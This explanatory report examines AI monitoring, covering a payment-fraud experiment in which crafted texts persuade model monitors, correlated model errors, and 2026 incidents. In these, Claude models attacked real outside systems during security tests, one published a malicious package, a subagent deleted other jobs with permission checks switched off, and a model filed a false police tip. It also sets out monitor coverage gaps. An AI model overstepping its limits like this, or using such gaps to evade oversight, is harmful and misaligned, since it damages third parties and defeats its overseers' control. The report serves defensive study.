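The two-source rule lets a fraud through if an attacker corrupts one source and a single monitor on another source approves by chance. This happened with 0.1% of the fraud items. A stricter version, which requires at least two approvals from outside any one source, stopped those frauds but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

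Accountants have long matched invoices against purchase orders and delivery records, and Zanolini doesn't claim to have invented the principle. Other researchers have recently applied it to AI agents. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) describes a system that checks each important field of an action and counts only sources that an attacker can't corrupt together. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues for counting separate origins of evidence instead of the number of agents that approve.

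Telling whether two records are independent sources is harder in a real company than in an experiment. If a clerk has updated the accounting entry from a forged invoice, the invoice and the entry both show the attacker's account, and a rule that counts them as two sources will allow the fraudulent payment.

### When no rule can work

Whether any rule can avoid both kinds of error depends on how the groups overlap. Let M be the set of all monitors. Let A be any group that an attack can fool into approving a fraud, and R any group that an attack can fool into refusing a correct payment. A rule that never pays a fraud and never blocks a correct payment exists exactly when

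A ∪ R ≠ M for every such A and R.

In words, no approving group and refusing group may between them include every monitor.

To see why, suppose that one such pair includes every monitor. On a correct payment, an attack makes every monitor in R refuse, and the remaining monitors approve. These all belong to A, so on another day an attacker can make them approve a fraud while the monitors in R refuse it. The gateway receives identical verdicts on both days. Whatever rule or weights it uses, it must treat the two payments alike, so it either pays the fraud or blocks the correct payment.

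The approving groups are the three columns, so the condition fails if the only monitors still approving after an attack all read the same source. This never happened in the pilot and happened once in the confirmation, when a text aimed at Gemma made ten monitors refuse at least half of the correct payments. The two that still mostly approved, Qwen and Gemma, were both reading the invoice, so a forged invoice could make them approve a fraud.

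No rule over the twelve monitors withstands every attack in the study. Zanolini had committed in advance to reporting this outcome as a negative result, and did so. The result was close: several of the ten monitors refused only 50% to 65% of the payments, and the condition held in 75% of random resamples of the data. But an attacker needs only one text that works, so the narrow margin is little comfort to a defender.

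Adding a much simpler monitor fixed the failure. Zanolini's plan included a second version of the pool with a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine that compares the payment's fields with the accounting entry. It doesn't interpret the justification, so only a false accounting entry can cause it to err. Under the attack that broke the pool of twelve, the rule engine and the two invoice readers all approve, so the approvals come from two sources. With the engine included, the condition held in every resample. The two-source rule then blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

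The repair depends on the combining rule as well as the engine. In a simple majority vote, the engine has only one of thirteen votes, and the persuaded models outvote it. Under the two-source rule, the engine's approval plus one from an invoice or portal reader is enough.

It isn't a complete defense either. If an attacker falsifies the accounting entry and also persuades every model to refuse, the engine refuses too, and a correct payment doesn't go through. To withstand b false records when every model has also been persuaded, a company needs 2b + 1 monitors that text can't persuade, each checking an independent record, so it needs three to withstand one false record.

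With three such monitors, the company might not need AI. Zanolini concedes this for payments whose records all have the same clearly marked fields. But the invoice in the experiment is an e-mail and the portal is a web page, so finding the amount requires some reading. Other actions, such as sending a message or changing code, may have no fields to compare.

### Larger models

The four models in the grid are small by current standards. In further runs that were not pre-registered, Zanolini replayed 340 of the pilot's items on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Opus and Astra gave a wrong verdict only when someone had altered the record they were reading. Argon made one additional mistake. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, behaved more like the small models, refusing 45% of the correct payments targeted by misleading justifications.

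More capable models therefore solved the problem of false warnings but not that of false records. A model that sees only a forged invoice has nothing to compare it with, however well it reasons. Among monitors running Opus and Astra, a simple majority vote and counting sources both stopped every fraud and allowed every correct payment in the test. The choice between those two rules matters most when an attacker can persuade some monitors but not others, while spreading the monitors over different sources matters either way.

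The replayed attacks were written for weaker models, so they are a mild test. Zanolini also tried attacks tailored to Opus. One set changed none of 640 verdicts. In another, the only text that had any effect was a failed attack that looked like a trace of tampering. Opus refused 11 of 40 correct payments when the invoice contained this text.

Zanolini then tested that reaction by adding a line to invoices that were correct and running each of 40 payments three times. Opus refused 30% of the payments when the line suggested tampering, 7% when it was a milder security note and none when it was neutral. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none. Each time it refused, Opus reported that all the fields matched and then cited the line as a reason not to trust the evidence.

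An accounts clerk might reasonably do the same, and these refusals count as errors only because the payments happened to be correct. Opus was also the only model that reasoned at length before answering these items, so the difference may come from the reasoning rather than the model itself.

The combining rule determines how many correct payments this caution blocks. Suppose the invoice and the portal both look suspicious, each of their readers independently refuses 30% of correct payments, and a rule engine approves based on the accounting entry. The two-source rule blocks a payment only if both readers refuse, so 91% of correct payments go through (1 − 0.3²). If all three must approve, 49% go through (0.7²).

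### Decisions without a record to check

All of these numbers come from one invented payment task with fictional suppliers. The monitors' instructions may also partly explain the clean result for fraud. With an earlier version of the instructions, Llama approved 6 of 20 plain frauds when it read the accounting entry, even without an attack. Zanolini rewrote the instructions before running any attacks, and acknowledges that this probably helped keep errors within their columns.

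The results should carry over best to actions a company can check in a similar way, such as refunds or changes of bank details. They don't cover a payment that matches every record but should never have been requested, for instance because an employee is stealing from the company.

They also don't cover judgments on which competent monitors may disagree, such as whether a violent story is fiction or a plan. Monitors may disagree about this because no record comparable to an accounting entry shows what the user intends. OpenAI's topic classifiers and safety reasoner read the same exchange, so they would fall in a single column of the grid. The account's history or a report from someone who knows the user could serve as a second source, but either would be much weaker evidence of intent than a bank account number is of fraud.

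### Errors that models share without an attacker

Models also make the same mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when they were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

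Later studies converted such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. In a test of ten judges, which were five open models with two sets of instructions each, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4.

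If the correlation stays the same as the panel grows, the formula's result cannot exceed 1/r. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families who judged whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding any number of similar ones could not raise that figure above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost always have been right. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

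A higher equivalent number doesn't always mean higher accuracy. Hossain and colleagues also combined six leading models with five weaker open ones. This mixture was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. GPT, Claude and Grok on their own reached 93.3%, because each was much better than the open models.

Evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labeling for online shops, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with correlations of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Errors were more strongly correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about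 future events went in much the same direction, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Pairing a leading model with a weaker open one reduced the correlation much more, to 0.07 in Hossain and colleagues' test, but it means including a worse judge.

Every judge in the panels tested by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues read the same item, so each panel had only one source. These studies can show how little independence a change of model brings, but not what a second source would add. They also measured ordinary errors, which did not predict joint failures under attack in Zanolini's experiment. A company needs to test for both, because a statistical correction for ordinary errors won't show which records an attacker can reach.

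### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

Software engineers ran into the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. The method works best if the teams make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do, using 27 programs written by students at two universities who were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

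The programs were individually very reliable, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of a million random inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Based on the test statistic in the paper, independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed all occurred at both universities. Some parts of the problem were harder than others. For example, more than one student forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

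Supporters of the method objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had concluded only that failures were not independent for this one problem. They added that a NASA-led group had since found the same with 20 programs written by other programmers under a process close to the one their critics recommended. They also noted that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so comparing the faults alone can't show that programs fail independently.

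Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. These shared failures occurred between programs from different companies' models and between programs in different languages. Many of the programs made the same geometric error, using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

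Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three with a majority vote. Most of the gain came from outvoting a few poor programs. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group of three failed on 419. Voting could not remove those 419 failures because at least two of the three programs were wrong each time. The number of inputs on which two or more programs failed together was also 419 in each of the three languages.

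## Anthropic's 2026 incidents: what the monitors read and what they missed

The twelve monitors in Zanolini's experiment read every payment, and each had a record to check it against. In 2026, Anthropic's monitoring of its own models often didn't cover everything they did or had no record to check it against. In security tests between January and July, Claude models broke into real outside systems, and Anthropic didn't know until it searched its records in late July.

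All four incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a machine on a test network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude's prompts stated that it had no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

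In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name and gained access to several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems.

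Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for someone to step in. PyPI's automated security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but the removal didn't lead anyone to Anthropic. Anthropic tried to contact the first three victims and reached two, neither of which had noticed the attack.

### One barrier and a sample of transcripts

Anthropic concluded in August that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Because that layer was a barrier rather than a monitor, it returned no score or verdict, and no later layer received a signal when it failed.

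Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can easily miss rare events. The first search covered 141,006 runs and found six that had attacked real systems. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 5% of those runs (a hypothetical rate), it would have had about a one in four chance of reviewing at least one of the six, and the monitor would still have had to detect the problem.

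Network logs, another possible source, show which outside addresses a machine contacts. In an environment that should contact none, any connection is suspicious, whatever the model writes about it. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In a follow-up letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar asked whether anyone had collected those logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. The office also asked again whether anyone saw unusual activity before July 23, a question Anthropic had not addressed in its reply to an earlier letter.

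Anthropic's testing before release gave no warning either, because it had never included a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended limits.

### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After that disclosure, Anthropic began its review and stopped all cybersecurity tests on July 23, and it identified three incidents the next day.

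Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. In a September assessment of the incidents, it reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and found the January incident in them. The first review had missed that incident because the transcript was never read, not because the incident was judged harmless.

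Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to security, and logs of subagents (agents started by other agents). The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for a second-stage review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

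Claude saw only what the first stage passed on, so it could not find an incident that left none of the signs the first stage looked for. The search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also already knew about these four when it designed the wider search.

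METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. Anthropic gave it access to transcripts from outside the incident period and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

### Replaying the monitors

Anthropic also tested whether monitors it used elsewhere would have caught the first three incidents. It ran them over the saved transcripts, with these results:

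| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked | Would have blocked | Would have blocked |
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% of actions denied | 7% denied | 55% denied |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | Flagged, probably only because the model wrote about the harm | About 50% flagged |

Anthropic's cyber classifiers stop customers from using its released models for hacking, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. Every version Anthropic tried triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of each transcript, probably because the opening instructions describe an attack exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet.

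These classifiers detect hacking, so they flag so much of what happens in a security test that Anthropic doesn't use them there. If they had stopped all 141,006 runs in the first review, about one stop in 23,500 would have involved a real victim. They respond to attack techniques, which are the same whether the target is real or fictional, so 100% recall on these incidents doesn't mean they can tell real targets from fictional ones.

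The auto-mode classifier comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where it checks each action before the agent carries it out. If the classifier denies an action, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. Anthropic believes the classifier would have prevented the harm in the Opus 4.7 incident and broadly stopped Mythos 5, but it mostly failed on the research model. That run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and the classifier is instructed not to block the intended activities of such exercises.

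The classifier and the model depended on the same description of the exercise. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope, so a monitor reading the transcript had no list to check a target against. A second classifier with the same instructions would probably have let the same actions through.

These denial rates also aren't the same as the chance of stopping an attack. After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to continue. If denials were independent, this would happen after about 7 actions on average at the Mythos 5 rate, 11 at the Opus 4.7 rate and 3,100 at the research model's rate. Real denials probably cluster, which would shorten the longest wait. But during an automated overnight test, there may be no user present to answer.

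### Reading the model's reasoning

The offline monitor reads transcripts after the fact. A Claude Opus 4.8 model with written instructions raises flags, and a second stage filters them. Anthropic designed the monitor mainly to catch sabotage, but also unusually reckless actions like those in the incidents.

The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as a reason to permit the actions.

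A 1% flag rate would mean about ten flags in a run of 1,000 actions, and a rule that sent every run with at least one flag to a person would have caught the incident. Anthropic still judged that the monitor would likely have missed it. Isolated flags may be too common in harmless runs, or too likely to be dropped in the second stage, for one or two to lead to a review.

By contrast, the monitor did flag the research model's run, but Anthropic thinks it probably would not have done so if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. The harm is hard to see from the run's actions and results alone.

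Removing the reasoning would therefore have helped with one incident and hurt with another. Running the monitor both with and without it and accepting a flag from either version would probably have caught all three, since the version with reasoning also flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack. The company would have to accept both versions' false alarms. A second AI model reading the full transcript would likely have added less, because monitors that share a source tend to fail together.

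Zanolini's monitors could check a misleading justification against an invoice or an accounting entry. The offline monitor had no comparable record of which systems were real, so it relied more on the model's own account.

Yet the transcript contained good evidence that the system was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without the earlier transcript, which included many hours of argument that everything was simulated. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the run. A monitor that reads each result in isolation might catch some of these cases, though probably not the research model's, where the tool results looked ordinary.

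Anthropic's investigators relied on Claude's written reasoning too. In July they reported that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September they thought they should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written. They had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with edits that made it clearer the internet was real, and the model behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. The first human review and the offline monitor had drawn on the same text, so their agreement was weak confirmation.

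### What a replay can't measure

A replay gives a monitor a finished transcript, but in live use a denial changes what happens next. Anthropic partly addressed this by rerunning the models from the points where auto mode would have denied an action. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target and went back to gathering information. Mythos 5 often tried a slight variation of the same action and was denied again. The research model rarely continued after a denial, but auto mode would have denied few of its actions. Anthropic ran only a limited number of these tests and doesn't know how often Mythos 5 would eventually have gotten past auto mode.

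The offline monitor also works after the fact, and all 15 systems installed the malicious package in the hour or less that it was online. Even with a 50% flag rate, an alert the next day would have come too late to protect the victims, though it would have helped them recover.

Someone had already found the three incidents, as with the real cases in OpenAI's test set, so the true recall may be lower. Flag rates on harmful runs also don't show how many harmless runs the same monitor would interrupt.

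Anthropic has since built a monitor that checks in real time for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In the replay it caught the incidents reliably, as expected, since Anthropic built it in response to them. Its performance on a different kind of failure is harder to predict.

Anthropic now also asks outside testers to give their monitors a written scope for each exercise, and to monitor network activity along with the model's reasoning and actions. These changes give monitors a list of permitted targets and a record that the model doesn't write, both of which the auto-mode classifier and the offline monitor lacked in the replay.

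### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

A correct flag can still fail at the next layer, as Anthropic found in its checks on training environments, the practice tasks in which models earn rewards for success. Some of these tasks have flaws that let a model earn the reward by cheating, and Anthropic suspects that training on them contributed to the incidents.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Mythos Preview, described an automated check that had found numerous flawed environments. The company hadn't measured the check's effectiveness and knew the check had missed some. By then Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on each flag. Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of those it was using, then reinstated the flagged ones only after repairs.

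Some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives. The pipeline used a "both must flag" rule, under which an environment was removed only if the software flagged it and a person agreed. Even perfect software could not have removed the environments that reviewers wrongly cleared. Anthropic did not say how many there were.

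Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with the people who own the environments to make the flags more precise. Stricter criteria should stop reviewers from dismissing some correct flags, but reviewers will spend more time on false ones. More precise flags would reduce both wrong dismissals and wasted time, particularly if alert fatigue had made reviewers quick to dismiss. Having a second reviewer check a random sample of dismissed flags would show how often the first reviewer was wrong.

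### How much internal traffic the monitors read

The offline monitor can flag only what it receives. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which thezvi quotes at length, gives the share of Anthropic staff's Claude traffic that each of two monitors reads. A security blogger's analysis of the report, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the same rates.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
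|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Opus 4.6, output only | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6, output only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding agents | Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 0.2% |
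| All traffic | Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

Opus 4.8 also reads everything that Opus 4.6 flags. According to rud.is, about half of the text from agent software reaches Opus 4.8 at some point.

The monitor with the widest coverage reads only the model's output. That includes the reasoning and the actions but not the results of earlier actions, which appear in the prompt. In the Mythos 5 replay, those results were better evidence than the reasoning, which misled the monitor. Anthropic replayed the other, better-informed monitor, so it isn't certain that the output-only monitor would have failed in the same way. If it did, the better-informed monitor would receive the case only if its own sampling selected it.

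The rud.is blogger places the cybersecurity incidents in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. This attribution is the blogger's own, and Anthropic describes the incidents as having taken place in an outside partner's environment. The effect of such a rate depends heavily on whether the company samples whole runs or individual actions. Suppose a harmful run has 1,000 actions, and the monitor flags half of those it reads. If the company samples whole runs, it has a 0.2% chance of reading this one. If it samples individual actions, it reads about two of them, and the chance of at least one flag is 63%. With the 1% flag rate from the Mythos 5 replay, that chance falls to 2%.

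Each week, researchers read by hand the roughly 50 trajectories (full records of an agent's work on a task) that pass the second-stage filter. At that pace, reading the 9.2 million transcripts from the September search would take more than 3,500 years, so Claude had to do most of the reading. The filter also matters because it determines which few cases the researchers see. Thezvi argues that missing true cases at random would matter less than consistently missing the same kind, because serious misbehavior missed at random would probably recur and eventually get through.

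Anthropic acknowledged that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in the monitors' coverage, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. When it asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they didn't name these. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March looking for flaws in the pipeline and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, but thezvi came to see this as less comforting than it first sounds.

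Thezvi recommends giving every output at least a small random chance of review, however harmless it looks. The 0.02% sample comes close to this, but Anthropic applies it inconsistently and excludes some non-coding uses from offline monitoring. Anthropic keeps logs of most of that traffic, so it could at least search them later.

In one incident, Anthropic had no record to search because it neither logged nor monitored the AI use of the employee involved. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one subagent deleted a large number of other computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would very likely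 have blocked the bypass. When Anthropic published the Risk Report, offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. By the end of August, the company had extended it to most other internal use of agents.

### 133 million exchanges without a biological filter

The same report describes the eleven-month gap on the contractor platforms, when about 133 million exchanges went through without biological classifiers. The Next Web reports that the "internal use" setting that switched off blocking also switched off the record of flags, so no later layer could receive them. Real-time blocking and later review therefore both depended on one setting, though they looked like separate layers.

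Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could later have Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them. Another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors deliberately try to get harmful answers, and 62 came from other work. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with information that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

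This is reasonable evidence against widespread abuse but weaker evidence about a single careful attacker. The Risk Report acknowledges that before April 2026 a vendor could probably have hired such a person for red-teaming work, where dangerous questions are part of the job. Staff read about 8% of the flagged red-teaming transcripts, so they had about an 8% chance of seeing any particular one. The review also can't show how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, partly because most conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take weeks of sustained work.

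Anthropic had published its first Risk Report in February, while the filters were still off, and had not treated the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. It has since raised that report's rating for biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low" and concluded that similar gaps are more likely than it had thought.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Another unnoticed action came to light in the autumn. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for information about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected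 webpages".

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A monitor that checked the action only against those instructions might have approved it. Similarly, a monitor without a list of permitted targets had little basis for blocking the research model's attack.

The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide detectives. Officials didn't explain why. This prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also meant that no detective followed up and found that there was no witness behind the tip. As with the package that PyPI removed, an outside system stopped the submission, and Anthropic learned nothing from it.

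Anthropic reported in early September that it had searched 481 million transcripts, but the search didn't lead it to disclose the tip. It isn't clear whether the search covered this task. Signs of internet access wouldn't have helped much anyway, because the model was supposed to visit websites.

Police say Anthropic told them it discovered the incident on September 28. Anthropic notified the department on October 7 and published its report two days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) also gives October 7 as the notification date.

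The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. They count from the night the model submitted the tip, which makes the delay 81 days, closer to three months than two. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, according to the discovery date it gave the police, and another nine to tell them. Reporting it on the day of discovery would have shortened the delay by only those nine days.

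## Raine v. OpenAI: hundreds of flagged messages and no view of the person

A lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that its monitor scanned every message and raised hundreds of flags that nobody considered together. This differs from the failure at Anthropic, where monitors often didn't scan the traffic that mattered. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August.

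### What the family alleges

The family's filing, *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored each message and image from September 2024 until Adam's death. The system allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

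The family alleges that OpenAI could have analyzed whole conversations for growing distress, ended dangerous ones and sent flagged messages to human reviewers, but chose not to do so in self-harm cases. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them.

The lawyers attribute the scores to OpenAI's own systems, but the passage that reports the scores doesn't explain how the lawyers obtained them. They may have run Adam's saved messages through the Moderation API, a classifier that OpenAI offers to software developers. If so, the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, which is weaker evidence than a log of what its pipeline flagged at the time.

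The complaint cites OpenAI documentation that gives the Moderation API an accuracy of up to 99.8% on self-harm content. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. If two messages in every 1,000 concerned self-harm, a classifier that never flagged anything would also be 99.8% accurate. The last image Adam uploaded allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk, although his earlier conversations made its meaning clear.

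### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer of November 25, 2025, it argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product and cited terms of service that prohibit asking for advice about self-harm (TechSpot). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" (PC Gamer).

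OpenAI argues in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's complaint quotes selective portions of the chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

The two sides' counts are compatible. If ChatGPT pointed Adam to help more than 100 times, it detected a possible crisis more than 100 times, and a later layer could have counted those replies as signals. It isn't clear that any later layer existed for self-harm. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025), published a week after the lawsuit, lists the safety measures then in use. It mentions human review for cases of potential harm to others, but only supportive replies and hotline referrals for suicidal users. If the list was complete, only the model in the conversation could combine self-harm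 signals.

The family later amended its complaint from "reckless indifference" to intentional misconduct, a more serious charge, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*. In February 2026 a judge coordinated 12 wrongful-death cases against OpenAI, including this one, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. By late July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' leadership team in August. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

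### From a message to a person

A message classifier can judge each text well and still miss a crisis, because people in danger also write messages that look ordinary.

To score a conversation, a monitor has to read the messages in order, because an early statement can change the meaning of a later question. The score still resets whenever the user opens a new chat.

Scoring an account requires a stored history across chats and a rule for how much old signals count. Account-level data also includes facts that no single message contains. The complaint alleges that by March Adam was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, often past 2 a.m. It also alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves details about users, had recorded that he was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". If so, OpenAI already combined information about him across conversations, but used it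 to personalize replies, not to assess risk.

An account still may not correspond to one person, since several people may share it and a banned user may open another. The company also never sees much of what matters about a person. OpenAI had Adam's conversations but knew about his family only from what he wrote. His family knew him but say they discovered the conversations only when they searched his devices after his death.

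### A running total and its false alarms

The simplest way to score an account is to add up its message scores. Suppose a system flags any message that scores above 0.5 and any account whose scores total more than 3 in a week. A user sends eight worrying messages in one week, scoring 0.30, 0.40, 0.35, 0.45, 0.40, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.45. The system flags none of the messages individually, but it flags the account because the scores total 3.1.

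Harmless messages rarely score exactly zero. If each scores 0.01, someone who sends 420 in a week reaches a total of 4.2 and sets off the alarm without writing anything worrying. The table compares three ways of scoring three users.

| User's week | Total (limit 3) | Average per message (limit 0.05) | Total of scores above 0.2 (limit 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 worrying messages, 40 harmless | 3.5, flagged | 0.073, flagged | 3.1, flagged |
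| 420 harmless messages | 4.2, flagged | 0.010 | 0 |
| 8 worrying messages, 420 harmless | 7.3, flagged | 0.017 | 3.1, flagged |

Averaging the scores clears the harmless heavy user but misses the troubled one, because homework questions dilute the eight messages that matter. Ignoring low scores gets all three right, but only because the example is tidy. If one harmless message in 100 scores 0.35 by chance, a user who sends 1,000 a week collects 3.5 points and crosses the limit. A running total also counts every message as new evidence, even when eight of them are about the same short story.

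The figures in the complaint show how hard it is to choose between averaging flags and counting them. Adam and ChatGPT allegedly exchanged more than 650 messages a day at the peak. Over a full week at that volume, 20 flagged messages would be about one in 230, which would barely change an average. But a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 230 harmless messages would also flag about 20 a week for any harmless user who chatted that much.

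The confidence scores would help separate the two. Chance false alarms should mostly fall just above the threshold, so 23 messages above 90% are much harder to explain by heavy use. Comparing users with their own past would also help. The alleged weekly count of flagged messages grew at least sixfold in about four months, but some of that growth may reflect heavier use, so the system would need to track the number of both flags and messages. Misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests poses the same problem.

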